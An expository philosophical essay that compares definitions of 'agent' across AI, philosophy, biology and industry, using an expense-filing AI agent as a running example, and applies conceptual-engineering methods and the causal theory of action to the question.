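# How to choose among definitions of agency for AI systems

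## The word "agent" and its different uses

Broadly speaking, an agent is something that can act, and agency is the ability to do so. Acting is more than merely being moved or producing outputs. Hardly anyone disputes this definition, because it leaves open what a thing needs in order to act. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers give incompatible answers to that question, so the same AI system can be an agent under one definition and not under another.

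The same program can be an agent under one definition but not under another. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes a program that files expense claims using the company's own model, Claude. The user provides photos of receipts from a business trip. The program transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, assigns a category and submits the claim through the employer's system. If that system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the program may stop, ask whether to look up the expense policy, and continue once the user agrees. Anthropic calls this an agent because the model "directs its own processes and tool use" instead of following a fixed script. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed a definition of minimal agency in 2009, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises in its entry *Agency*. It requires, among other things, that a thing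 keep itself in existence through its own metabolism. A bacterium does this but the expense program doesn't, so the program lacks even minimal agency under this definition.

These two verdicts rest on different definitions of agency. Both parties could inspect the same code and the same filed claims and still disagree, so more facts about the software won't settle the matter by themselves. The question is what standard anyone should use to choose one definition over another. The choice has some importance because people who call a thing an agent tend to go on to ask what it wants, whether it is dangerous and who answers for what it does.

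### How different fields use the word

The word "agent" has at least two everyday uses that predate computers. In the first, an agent acts on someone else's behalf, as an estate agent does. Law and economics define this sense more exactly, as acting for a principal, the way an attorney acts for a client. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, think the legal rules on authority, loyalty and delegation are a useful model for AI systems. In the second, much broader sense, an agent is anything that has an effect on something else, as a cleaning agent does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, agency in this sense is virtually everywhere, because any two things that interact causally act on each other.

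AI textbooks use a slightly narrower sense than the one in "cleaning agent". Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* defines an agent, in the chapter *Intelligent Agents*, as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A robot perceives through cameras and acts through motors. A piece of software receives keystrokes and network packets, and acts by writing files or displaying text. Mathematically, an agent's behaviour is a function f: P* → A, where P* is the set of possible percept sequences (each a complete history of what the agent has perceived so far) and A is the set of actions. Their toy example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, whose function amounts to one rule: if the current square is dirty, suck; otherwise, move to the other square.

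Russell and Norvig add a caveat that people who quote their definition often leave out. They offer the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems" and deny that it divides the world into agents and non-agents. They point out that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" on perceiving "2 + 2 =", but this would hardly help anyone understand it. So their definition can't show that an AI system is an agent in any sense that sets it apart from the calculator.

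Wooldridge (1999), in a chapter also titled *Intelligent Agents*, narrows the definition slightly to a computer system that can act autonomously in some environment to meet its design objectives. He concedes that the field has no universally accepted definition and agrees on little beyond the importance of autonomy. In *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*, a chapter of another standard textbook, Poole and Mackworth define an agent even more broadly, as something that acts in an environment. Their examples include a worm, a lamp and a corporation.

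Philosophers usually use "agent" in a much more demanding sense, to mean a being that can act intentionally. Suppose someone intentionally turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar. Alerting the burglar still counts as something the person did, because it resulted from an intentional act. Lightning that startled the same burglar would not have done anything in this sense. On the standard theory of agency, the difference is that mental states such as beliefs and desires cause the person's movement in the right way. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, compares this use with the one in AI and finds that the main difference is in the goals: designers and users supply an artificial agent's goals, whereas philosophers expect an agent to have its own goals and to have deliberated about them.

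In biology, the standard example of an agent is a living organism, and definitions require features of life but little mental capacity. Barandiaran and colleagues describe an agent as a unified entity, distinguishable from its surroundings, that does something by itself in accord with a goal or norm. Bacteria qualify without representing any goal, because their goal is to continue existing. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes that some definitions treat agency and self-maintenance as equivalent, though not all biologists tie the two so closely.

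In the software industry, the word was for a while close to useless. Simon Willison, a programmer who collects definitions of it, once gathered 211 of them on Twitter and had a language model sort them into 13 groups. By September 2025, he thought that engineers had converged on one. *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) defines an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The agreement didn't reach far beyond the people who build such systems. A month later, Willison's collection *19 posts tagged “agent-definitions”* had two more entries that don't match. OpenAI defines an agent as a system that can work independently on behalf of the user, much as an estate agent acts for a client, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compares an agent to an employee or an intern.

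Willison also says that humans have agency and AI agents, "despite the name", don't, since only humans form their own goals and answer for their decisions. He says this in passing, without arguing for it, but it shows that someone can use the label every day and still deny that the systems have agency. The label "AI agent" describes how engineers have built a system and doesn't establish whether it has agency.

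### From a language model to an AI agent

A language model is a program that computes which token, a word or part of a word, is likely to come next in a text. Developers start with a very large network of adjustable numbers, run it over enormous amounts of text and gradually change the numbers to improve the predictions. Further training makes the continuations resemble helpful replies. To produce an answer, the software picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

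Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, accept that most current AI systems are still essentially token-prediction machines. They add that the networks' many layers allow them to hold higher-order patterns, some of which function rather like categories, and that the systems can generalise to new cases. Saying that a model "only predicts the next token" is therefore a fair description of its output but a poor guide to its internal processing.

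On its own, a model produces text and nothing else. A person has to read the text and do something about it. To turn the model into an AI agent, engineers add software around it, which they call a harness, and some tools, such as a web browser, a file system or an employer's expense system. The process then runs roughly like this:

1. The harness gives the model a goal, a set of instructions and a description of the available tools.
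2. The model outputs text that requests an action, for instance opening a certain file.
3. The harness carries out the request, or blocks it if the user hasn't permitted it, and adds the result to the text.
4. The model continues from the longer text, which may mean requesting another action or changing course.
5. The loop ends when the task is complete, when the model's output hands a question back to the user, or when some other stopping condition applies.

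The growing text serves as short-term memory, since each step starts from a record of the earlier ones. For long-term memory, Willison says the most promising method is to add more tools, which let the model save notes and retrieve them later. In some systems, the goal comes from another language model instead of a person.

The same model can be used in both a chatbot and an AI agent. Whether the model is an agent is therefore a separate question from whether the combination of model, harness, tools and environment is one. People who argue about "Claude" or "ChatGPT" often don't make clear whether they mean the model or the whole combination.

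### Six test cases

A definition is easiest to judge by what it includes and excludes, and six cases between them put pressure on most of the candidates.

- A thermostat. It has a sensor and two rules: too cold, heating on; temperature fine, heating off. Wooldridge treats it as an agent, though he grants that people aren't used to thinking of it as one.
- A bacterium, which has no nervous system and presumably no beliefs, but reliably moves away from harmful substances and keeps itself alive.
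- A chess engine. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, argues that one can sometimes understand its moves better by ascribing goals to it, such as capturing the opponent's queen. The same method gives nothing in the case of a pocket calculator, because there is no state that a calculator keeps seeking out or maintaining.
- A company. It consists of agents, and Chai and Railton hold that an organised group can also be capable of agency in its own right. Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to credit a group with beliefs and intentions.
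- A language model answering one prompt, with no tools. It starts only when someone sends it text, and it affects the world only through whoever reads the reply.
- A tool-using AI agent that works for hours on a task, with the same model inside. Anyone who counts this as an agent and the single answer as none has to say what the tools, the memory and the loop contribute.

The verdicts below are from a first pass at applying the four definitions. The philosophical column follows most defenders of the standard theory, who hold that an agent must really have the mental states in question.

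| Case | AI textbook: senses and acts | Philosophy: acts intentionally | Biology: maintains itself | Industry: model, tools, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | yes | no | no | no |
| Bacterium | yes | no | yes | no |
| Chess engine | yes | disputed | no | no |
| Company | yes | disputed | no | no |
| Language model, one prompt | yes | disputed | no | no |
| AI agent working for hours | yes | disputed | no | yes |

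No two columns are the same. The textbook column excludes nothing, as expected, because the textbook definition wasn't meant to separate agents from non-agents.

### What agency is not

People confuse agency with several related concepts, probably most often intelligence. A system can have either one without the other. On Dung's account, bacteria have a minimal kind of agency without being intelligent. A system that works out the structure of proteins does something that looks very intelligent, but Chai and Railton note that people don't typically consider it an agent, because it only predicts and categorises. Chai and Railton do think agency and intelligence are causally connected, since acting and seeing what happens is a powerful way to learn.

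Consciousness, meaning subjective experience, is more contentious. Dung defines agency without reference to it, partly because consciousness is so hard to investigate that a definition relying on it would be hard to apply. This is a reason to prefer such a definition, but it doesn't show that an unconscious agent is possible, and Dung leaves open whether some forms of agency require experience. The question was still under debate in May 2026, when a panel at a symposium on agency held by the Montreal research consortium IVADO (2026) discussed whether agency requires consciousness or whether behaviour is enough.

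"Autonomy" has at least three meanings. Engineers call a car autonomous if it drives without human intervention. For Russell and Norvig, a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of what it has perceived. They illustrate this lack with the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes inside to inspect the burrow, and comes out to fetch the caterpillar. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back and inspects the burrow again, and she will do so dozens of times without learning. Philosophers often mean the capacity to set the rules by which one acts, which a driverless taxi can lack entirely even if it is highly autonomous in the engineers' sense. Spiegel reports philosophers' complaint that the engineers' usage blurs autonomy with mere automatic operation.

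A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. Every moral agent is an agent, but *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* points out that not every agent is a moral agent, because moral agency requires accountability. Infants and many animals act without being answerable for it. Infants still have moral status, meaning that they matter morally for their own sake, so moral status is distinct from moral agency. Calling a program an agent therefore doesn't show, without further premises, that it is to blame for a false expense claim or that switching it off would wrong it.

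### Three questions about one word

The dispute over the expense program involves three separate questions: what the word "agent" means now, what agency is, and what people should mean by the word.

A definition of "agent" can answer three different questions. The first is what people mean by the word, and evidence about usage shows that they mean several things. The second is whether people, animals and perhaps machines share some property, and what that property consists in. The third is what the word should mean, which depends on what people need it for. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) separates conceptual analysis, which spells out the conditions under which an existing concept applies, from conceptual engineering, which designs a concept to serve some purpose. Its example is the difference between the ordinary idea of chance and the mathematician's probability measure.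 Statisticians needed something more exact than the ordinary idea, so a complaint that "probability measure" isn't what people mean by "chance" would have missed the point.

It is unclear how independent the second and third questions are. Dung defends his account of agency by its usefulness and says that readers can take this defense in two ways. They can regard usefulness as all there is to ask for, or they can treat it as evidence that the account is true, since its truth would explain its usefulness. If that's right, much of the work of choosing a definition can be done before anyone decides whether agency has a nature to be discovered. But someone who thinks it does will still want to say, at some point, that a useful definition is false.

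The clash between Anthropic and Barandiaran and colleagues seems partly milder because Anthropic stipulated a meaning for customers and policymakers, while Barandiaran and colleagues were making a claim about what agency is. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* allows that different fields may require different concepts, so perhaps the two definitions can coexist. But Barandiaran and colleagues did not mean theirs for biologists alone. They thought it showed how much engineers still lacked for "the development of artificial forms of agency". The word Anthropic chose to describe software also affects how people other than the software's designers understand events, and an employer who learns that "the agent" filed a false claim may well conclude that nobody in the office filed it.

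## Conceptual engineering: how a definition is designed and defended

Conceptual engineers ask what people need a definition for and whether a different one would serve them better. An employer whose software has filed a false expense claim needs a definition of "agent" that leaves someone responsible for the claim. A biologist who studies bacteria needs something different, and so does an engineer who has to decide which programs may spend money unsupervised. *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett 2020) was the first volume devoted entirely to the subject, though philosophers had been redesigning concepts long before the name became common.

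### From a purpose to a definition in use

Designing a definition starts with a purpose. In their introduction to the volume, Cappelen and Plunkett give a form that many proposals fit: a certain group of people should use concept X instead of concept Y, in certain circumstances, for certain purposes. How one fills in the blanks matters a great deal. A proposal that everyone should define an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop is hopeless, because biologists would lose their word for what they study. It is more modest, and easy to defend, to propose that programmers define it that way when they discuss software with each other.

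The next step is to identify the defects of the present concept, which Cappelen and Plunkett sort into four rough kinds: a concept can hinder justice, get in the way of knowledge, impair people's reasoning, or fail to match the divisions that exist in the world. "Agent" plausibly impairs reasoning, since a person can start an argument with the programmers' sense and, without noticing, finish it with the sense in which an employee is an agent. Whether a feature is a defect usually depends on the definition's purpose. Russell and Norvig's definition covers a pocket calculator, which does no harm to their project of analysing systems but would make the definition useless to someone listing programs that need supervision.

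Anyone who finds a defect in a concept can accept the defect, or improve, replace or abandon the concept. Chalmers, in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, distinguishes between designing a new concept and repairing an old one, and between keeping the old word and choosing a different one. Calling the expense program a "tool-using model" would avoid most of the confusion about "agent", but it would also lose the connection to what lawyers and philosophers have worked out about agents. Anyone who wanted to use part of that work would have to argue for it separately.

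Guido Löhr, a philosopher who writes on the ethics of AI, divides the work of changing a concept among three roles, which one person can combine. The conceptual ethicist first looks for problems with existing concepts. There may be a new kind of thing that no concept fits, or one that two rival concepts seem to fit, such as a chatbot that seems to be partly a person and partly an object. Or a technology may be changing a concept in a way that clashes with people's values. The conceptual engineer then designs a replacement within constraints set by the ethicist and estimates what else it might disrupt. Next, the ethicist judges whether the new concept is better than the present one and, separately, whether it should be introduced, since even a better concept could meet too much resistance or cause too much disruption. Finally, the conceptual activist tries to get people to adopt it through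 books, interviews or changes in social norms, and if that goes badly, the ethicist and engineer start again.

Löhr's standard for the assessment is reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their judgements about particular cases, their general principles and their background beliefs until these fit together. He admits that ethicists have long worked this way. He thinks the new name is useful mainly because it makes them state what they were already doing, and perhaps do it more carefully.

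### Carnap's requirements and the zoologists' fish

The best-known precursor of the method is explication, which Rudolf Carnap set out in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Explication replaces an inexact concept, taken from everyday life or an earlier stage of science, with a more exact one. Carnap wanted people to say first, roughly, which use of the word they had in mind. Someone explicating "salt" should say whether they mean the stuff in the kitchen or the much larger class of compounds that chemists call salts. He then set four requirements for the replacement:

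- Similarity. People can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one, though Carnap allowed considerable differences.
- Exactness. Explicit rules govern its use and connect it to a system of other scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness. It figures in many general statements, meaning empirical laws or, for a logical concept, theorems.
- Simplicity. It is as simple as the other three requirements permit.

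Carnap's example was fish. In the older everyday sense, a fish was more or less any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists came to use a narrower concept, which Carnap called "piscis" to keep the two apart. A piscis is a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water and has gills throughout its life. This concept fits the old usage badly because it excludes whales and many other water animals. Zoologists preferred it because the remaining animals have far more in common, so you can infer a good deal more about an animal from knowing it is a piscis. They gave up some similarity to the old concept to gain fruitfulness, and Carnap thought they were right to.

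The AI textbooks' definition of an agent as anything that senses and acts does poorly on the same test. It is very simple, but thermostats, worms and corporations have little in common beyond satisfying it. The definition does better if theorems count, because mathematicians can prove things about any system that maps percepts to actions. Dung assesses definitions of agency using a longer list of six virtues.

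Carnap held that an explication can't be true or false, only more or less satisfactory. Some related questions are still factual, such as whether whales have gills and how many generalisations hold for the animals that do. But on his view, two scientists could explicate "agent" in different ways and both results could be satisfactory.

### Definitions for moral and practical purposes

Carnap's requirements suit science, but people also use concepts to make laws and assign blame. *Two kinds of conceptual engineering* (Veit and Browning, 2026) distinguishes naturalist from moral conceptual engineering by purpose, since both use the same methods. It uses the examples of health and animal welfare to show how the two purposes can place conflicting demands on a concept, and how agreement between those demands can strengthen it. The concept of an agent can face the same conflict, since a scientist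 may want to use it to predict what a thing will do, while a court wants to use it to establish who did what.

The standard example of a definition with a moral purpose is Sally Haslanger's 2000 definition of "woman". On this definition, someone is a woman if and only if others systematically subordinate her (economically, politically, legally or socially) and mark her out for this treatment by observed or imagined bodily features that they take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction. Haslanger wanted concepts that would help people notice and fight injustice, so she made subordination part of the definition. As a result, a woman whom nobody subordinates doesn't count as a woman, contrary to ordinary usage. Haslanger accepted this for the sake of her purpose, but the definition would work poorly for other purposes, such as a hospital's patient records.

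Amie Thomasson, in a chapter of the volume by Burgess and colleagues, starts one step earlier, with what an existing concept already does for people. She compares this to reverse-engineering malware. The analyst may have no record of what the author intended, so she works out what the program does and can do. Thomasson draws on two notions of function from the philosophy of biology. A thing's function can be what its ancestors did that explains why copies of them survived, or what the thing now contributes to a larger system. Words can have functions in either sense without anyone having intended them. Once people know what a concept has been doing, they can decide what it should do now and redesign it to do that. Sometimes the right decision is to scrap it, as with racial terms like "quadroon", which helped sustain slaveholding and colonial societies.

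Reverse-engineering the concept of an agent reveals at least three functions. People use the concept to predict a thing's behaviour from what it is trying to achieve, to separate what someone did from what merely happened to them, and to identify who must answer for a result. These functions go together so reliably for adult humans that hardly anyone needs separate words for them. But people can predict a chess engine's moves by asking what it is trying to achieve, even though it makes no sense to ask the engine to answer for a lost game. A redesigned concept of agency could therefore serve one of these functions better and another worse.

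The choice of a concept is still not arbitrary, because facts about the world can make one concept better than another for a given purpose. Thomasson has a child with a deadly nut allergy. For keeping the child alive, the botanical category of tree nuts is better than the category of things whose names contain "nut", which includes coconuts and doughnuts but leaves out cashews and pistachios. Thomasson deliberately leaves aside the question of which purposes people should have. Two parties who want "agent" for incompatible ends can therefore each use her method to design a good definition, but neither can use it to show that the other's end is wrong.

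Thomasson also warns that redefining a word can disturb the concepts and practices connected to it. Bernard Gert, Charles Culver and K. Danner Clouser studied proposals by some doctors to redefine "death" so that surgeons could remove organs sooner and transplants would be more likely to succeed. These doctors had considered only the medical uses of the word, but people also use it to decide when to prepare a funeral and when to pay survivors' benefits. Gert, Culver and Clouser concluded that it is almost never appropriate to redefine a widely used word in order to change a particular practice. Thomasson treats this as a caution rather than a rule, and considers the extension of marriage to same-sex couples worth the disturbance. "Agent" is at least as entangled as "death", because it is tied to action, intention and fault. A safety engineer who widens it to cover every risky program will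 disturb these related concepts too, even if she hasn't considered them.

### What a conceptual engineer changes

Philosophers disagree about what conceptual engineers change. Herman Cappelen holds that engineers change a word's extension (the set of things it applies to) and its intension (roughly, the condition that determines this set in any possible situation). Mark Pinder makes the more modest claim that engineers change speaker meaning, which is what a particular speaker intends to convey on a particular occasion. An author can do this by announcing a definition at the start of a paper, even if the word keeps its usual meaning everywhere else. Edouard Machery, following many psychologists, takes a concept to be the body of information that people retrieve by default when they classify things or draw conclusions about them, so on his view engineers change a concept largely by changing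 what people believe.

Anthropic's definition of an agent shows how much these differ. By publishing it, the company settled what it means by the word in its own document, which is all that Pinder requires. Readers may still picture an agent by default as somebody with plans of their own. Whether the English word "agent" now has a new extension depends on much more than one company's document.

Löhr thinks all three accounts are faulty because they cover only application conditions, meaning what must be true of a thing for a word to apply to it. They leave out the consequences of application, meaning what people may infer and do once they have applied the word. Like other pragmatists about language, he thinks a conceptual engineer works on entitlements and commitments between people. If a woman tells a friend that her cat is pregnant, the friend becomes entitled to infer that she has a pet,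 and perhaps to ask for a kitten. When same-sex marriage became legal throughout Mexico in 2022, the new concept committed the authorities to marrying couples whom some of them had previously turned away.

### Why application conditions are only half of a definition

Löhr argues that a proposal in the ethics of AI has to specify the consequences of applying a concept as well as the conditions for applying it. In his view, counting robots as "persons" is neither good nor bad in itself. It matters because of how people will then treat robots and each other, so nobody can assess the proposal until its author says what follows from the label. An author who doesn't say is still taking a position, because readers will assume that the old consequences apply.

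The consequences a term already carries often make no sense for the new cases. If a robot can be a friend, its owner owes it loyalty, yet people can hardly be friends with something they would sell as soon as the next model came out. If it can be a colleague, the company might have to consider it for promotion. If it can be a person, nobody may sell it, and it has the right to refuse work and apply for a passport. One could keep the label and cancel these consequences, but Löhr warns that once some persons have no rights, "person" no longer serves its main purpose, and the humans it protects may be worse off.

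Löhr finds the same gap in Sven Nyholm's discussion of whether robots can be colleagues. Nyholm takes his conditions from an existing account that says colleagues work at a similar level of a hierarchy, pursue the same or related tasks, and can judge each other's success better than friends and family can. He concludes that robots can't be colleagues because the robots of the time fail these conditions. Löhr objects that this conclusion matters only if the present use of "colleague" is the best one, and Nyholm assumes this without argument.

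Löhr's claim that an extension is never good or bad in itself is only about the ethics of AI, but it probably holds well beyond ethics. In Carnap's fish example, the zoologists' extension is better than the old one because of what a zoologist may infer on learning that an animal belongs to it. Its fruitfulness therefore also depends on the consequences of applying the term.

Suppose the employer's finance department decides to call a program an agent if it chooses its own steps and can submit claims without approval. One manager adds that an agent's claims are its own, so the employee who started it isn't answerable for them. Another adds that every agent must have a named employee who answers for its claims, and that the department must keep a record of each step it takes. The managers apply the word to the same programs but disagree about what follows from it, including who answers for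 a claim. Arguing about whether the expense program "is really an agent" wouldn't reveal that disagreement.

### The charge of changing the subject

Peter Strawson objected to Carnap in 1963 that replacing a puzzling everyday concept with an exact scientific one doesn't solve the puzzle and only serves "to change the subject". The objection clearly has force for agency. Someone may wonder whether the expense program does anything at all in the sense that an accountant does. A friend could tell her how engineers define agency, but that wouldn't answer her question.

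Cappelen generalises the worry to any change in a word's extension or intension. If the conditions for being an X change, how can the reformer claim to have improved people's understanding of X? Thomasson, in her chapter for Burgess and colleagues, replies that people can stay on the same subject if the concept keeps the same function. One function of the concept of marriage is to mark out close relationships that a society protects with a special legal status. Including same-sex couples counts as an improvement to the concept because it served this function better.

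Cappelen doubts that words have functions. He argues that people use the word "salmon" in all sorts of ways, and that the only function these uses share is to talk about salmon. That function doesn't help us decide whether someone who has changed which things the word applies to is still on the same subject. Thomasson answers that a word can have a function even if people use it in many ways, just as forks have a function even though people do many things with them. She adds that some words have functions other than picking out a kind of thing. On Stephen Yablo's account, for instance, nouns for numbers let scientists state in a finite sentence laws that would otherwise take infinitely many sentences.

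Thomasson seems to have the stronger case, but her reply depends on people agreeing about the function. An opponent of same-sex marriage could have said that the function was to regulate the raising of children by their biological parents, and that the reformers had therefore changed the subject. People who disagree about whether "agent" is for predicting behaviour or for assigning responsibility can reach the same deadlock. Thomasson would say that "same subject" is also a vague expression that people can define to suit their purposes. That is consistent, but it uses her method to defend her method, so somebody with Strawson's doubts has no reason to accept it.

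*The Old Problem Problem* (2026) discusses a stronger version of the objection, that even an engineer who stays on the subject may fail to solve the original problem. A related worry is that engineers answer questions nobody was asking. The paper responds with a more pluralist picture of conceptual engineering. Some pluralism seems right for agency, because it raises different kinds of questions. Which programs should need permission before they spend money is a fairly new question, and a new definition may be just what it needs. Whether a program can act in the sense that a person does is an old question that no stipulation will answer. The main danger is that someone will show that a program is an agent in the engineers' sense and then conclude that it is at fault in the ordinary sense. Löhr's requirement that authors list what follows from the label gives some protection, because they,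 or at least their readers, will notice that fault isn't on the list.

### The charge that nobody controls meanings

Even a well-designed concept is of limited use if nobody adopts it, and Cappelen is pessimistic about adoption. As an externalist about meaning, he holds that a word's meaning depends largely on things outside any speaker's head: the judgements of experts, the history of the word, patterns of use across a community, and what the world is like. No individual controls these, and Cappelen thinks nobody understands very well how they combine. He still supports conceptual engineering, but expects many projects to fail.

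Attempts to change a word's meaning can also do harm. Gibbons, in *Conceptual Engineering and the Dynamics of Linguistic Intervention*, points out that an intervention can produce the opposite of what its author wanted. For instance, a company might call its software an agent to warn customers that it needs watching, but leave them thinking that it can run unsupervised. Rachel Sterken, in another chapter of the volume by Burgess and colleagues, considers a speaker who has adopted Haslanger's definition of "woman" and announces, "We need to get rid of women." The speaker means that subordination should end, but her friend is horrified. Sterken thinks the horror can be useful, because it may make him ask what the speaker means and reconsider how he uses the word. But she concedes that this won't always work and that the speaker risks misleading people for a long time.

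Pinder's view offers a partial way out, since any author can fix a speaker meaning for the length of a paper. Institutions can set meanings more widely. Astronomers have an official concept of a planet, and a legislature can change who counts as married. Queloz and Bieber, in *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, think that professions which depend on coordinated conceptual innovation can have good reasons for this sort of control. But in a liberal democracy, they argue, it shouldn't be easy for anyone to change the concepts everyone else thinks with, so the difficulty of implementation isn't a defect to overcome. This suggests that a safety standard or a contract can define "agent" within its own scope, while a company that wants to change what the public means by the word should have to persuade people.

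*Conceptual economics Contra conceptual engineering* (2026) goes further and rejects altogether the engineering picture, in which a philosopher extracts a concept, repairs it and returns it to use. It argues that concepts exist only in social practices, which it calls conceptual economies, where people continually create, reproduce, contest and police them. Nobody can step outside such an economy to design a concept. Implementation is then not a separate problem, because anyone who proposes a definition is already helping to maintain or change the concept.

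The recent history of "agent" fits this description quite well. By Willison's account, engineers converged on one definition even though nobody had the authority to impose it. Still, the argument affects how conceptual engineers see their role more than it affects their method. A participant in a conceptual economy should expect to be one voice among many, but she still has to decide which definition to support. For that she needs a purpose, an account of what is wrong with the present concept, and some idea of what will follow if her proposal catches on.

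### The Four-Fold Framework for artificial agency

Scientists in basic research, which seeks knowledge without an immediate use in view, already call some of their automated systems agents. Van Lier (2023), in *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency*, asks how they should decide what to mean by the word. She wants to describe systems that take an active part in experiments. An experimenter intervenes on something and observes it to learn how it behaves. A system plays an active role if it can do both by itself, unlike a microscope, which is passive because a scientist uses it to observe. Van Lier's main example comes from quantum computing, where noise easily corrupts qubits, the basic units of quantum information. Researchers had designed neural networks to detect and correct these errors during a computation, but at the time they had shown this only in simulation.

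Van Lier recommends using four ways of modelling agency side by side. She takes three from the philosopher Matti Sarkia and adds the fourth herself.

Gricean modelling builds an agent up from simple parts. Paul Grice imagined a series of creatures in increasingly difficult living conditions, and gave each one only the capacities that it needed to survive and that showed in its behaviour. Van Lier sketched a similar series of scientists. The juvenile scientist learns the regularities of its environment by trial and error, the hypothesising scientist has built up a body of hypotheses on its own, the collaborating scientist compares its work with that of others, and the contributing scientist produces work that the community accepts. She placed most of the research systems of the time somewhere between the juvenile and the hypothesising scientist. The stages depend on what the modeller is interested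 in. Nyholm wanted to know who is responsible when an automated system kills someone, so his series ends with a responsible agent, and its later stages differ in how closely somebody supervises the system.

Analogical modelling compares the AI system with something more familiar. Van Lier suggests comparing it with a human scientist, an instrument such as a microscope, or a state or corporation, which can seem to act over and above its members. The instrument is a useful comparison because nobody thinks it is an agent, so any feature that the AI system has and the instrument lacks may be part of what makes something an agent.

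Theoretical modelling means looking for features that all agents share, whatever they are made of. Van Lier uses three conditions from Christian List and Philip Pettit: an agent has states that depict how things are, states that specify how it requires things to be, and a capacity to intervene when the two don't match. The error-correcting networks met these conditions in simulation, since they detected noise, had learned which corrections to make, and made them. Van Lier also applies the conditions to self-driving laboratories, in which an algorithm plans each experiment and a robot performs it. The algorithm fails because it can't intervene on its own, but the laboratory as a whole passes. Van Lier expects some readers to find the conditions too broad because they admit a laboratory. A thermostat arguably passes as well, if its sensor reading counts as depicting the temperature.

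Conceptual modelling, van Lier's own addition, studies what a term means instead of the thing it refers to. The modeller separates a stable core of meaning from details that vary between users. For "artificial agent", a rough core might be that something is constructed and can act for itself. A corporation fits because people construct it by working together, and an AI system fits because programmers build it. To find out what researchers mean by the term, van Lier proposes starting from a definition in one of their papers. Her example is from Ried and colleagues, who define agents as acting on their environment and developing their own patterns of response instead of following pre-programmed ones. The modeller rewrites the definition as a set of conditions, searches a large collection of papers for passages that fit, revises the conditions based on the results, and searches again. This partly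 answers Strawson's objection, because it shows how far a proposed definition would depart from the concept researchers already use.

Van Lier offers a procedure but doesn't carry it through to a definition of artificial agency. The procedure is good for producing candidate definitions and finding where they conflict. It is less helpful for choosing between them, since she gives no rule for cases where, say, a laboratory is an agent under the theoretical model but not under the analogy with a human scientist. Early on, she also rules out dropping the word "agency". People object that AI systems aren't alive, can't consciously reflect and perhaps have no body to act with, and she treats these objections as standards that a good definition must meet or explain away.

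One of Van Lier's reasons for keeping the term "agent" is that it shows what developers are aiming for. By Löhr's standards this is risky, because people who hear the word will draw conclusions about the system in front of them, not the one developers hope to build. Van Lier does consider such consequences, though. She says that calling a system an agent changes what people expect of it and how they deal with it, but that these expectations needn't include blame. Her example is dogs, which people put on a leash but don't blame for what they do.

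## Agency as acting for reasons

The most common view in philosophy is that agents are beings that can act for reasons. An employee who submits a hotel bill wants her money back and believes that submitting the bill will get it, so she has a reason for submitting it. The expense program submits the same bill through the same system, but whether it also has a reason depends on what acting for a reason requires. Some philosophers require little more than a belief and a desire that lead to the behaviour, while others require so much that small children don't qualify.

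### The standard theory

According to the standard theory of agency, to be an agent is to be able to act intentionally. In its simplest version, a person does something intentionally if she meets four conditions:

- Desire. She wants a certain result.
- Belief. She believes that what she does will bring about the result, or at least make it more likely.
- Causation. The desire and the belief cause her to do it.
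- The right way. They cause it in the normal manner and not through some fluke.

The employee meets all four, and she needn't think about any of them at the time. Donald Davidson, who laid the groundwork for the theory, imagined a cook who adds spice to a stew to improve the taste without thinking about it. Davidson held that the cook acts intentionally, because if he had been aware of his desire and belief, he would have reasoned from them to adding the spice. Many later philosophers, notably Michael Bratman, list intentions separately, since wanting something and knowing how to get it don't commit a person to doing it. Someone can want to see Greece, believe that a cheap flight would get her there, and still have no plan to go.

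Davidson defended the causal condition in a 1963 paper, *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*. People often have a reason to do something but do it for a different reason. Suppose the employee files her claim on a Friday. She wants the money, and she also wants to please a manager who likes claims in before the weekend. Both desires justify filing on Friday, but she may have filed only for the money. Something other than justification must then make it true that she filed because of one desire and not the other. Davidson's answer was that only one desire caused her to file. He challenged anyone who disagreed to explain the "because" in some other way.

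Several philosophers of the time thought that reasons couldn't be causes. They argued that a cause must be distinct from its effect, whereas the desire to file a claim is logically connected to filing it. Davidson replied that logical connections depend on how people describe things. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic alone, yet the cause may be a dropped match, which is distinct from the fire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers now think this objection to the causal view failed. But Davidson's own argument is more of a challenge than a proof, and a few philosophers still explain actions by their goals without treating the goals as causes.

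The causal condition is important for AI because a language model can produce a sensible justification for almost anything. If the expense program outputs "I filed this because the trip was for business", that sentence may justify the claim, but on Davidson's view it gives the program's reason only if a state with that content caused the filing.

### Deviant causal chains

The fourth condition has caused the most trouble. In Davidson's example, a climber holding another man on a rope intends to loosen his grip to rid himself of the weight and danger. The intention unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His mental states caused exactly the movement they would justify, but he didn't drop the man intentionally, or really do anything at all. In Roderick Chisholm's example, a nephew intends to kill his uncle for the inheritance. While driving to the uncle's house, he accidentally runs over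 a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew does act, since he drives the car, but he doesn't intentionally kill anyone.

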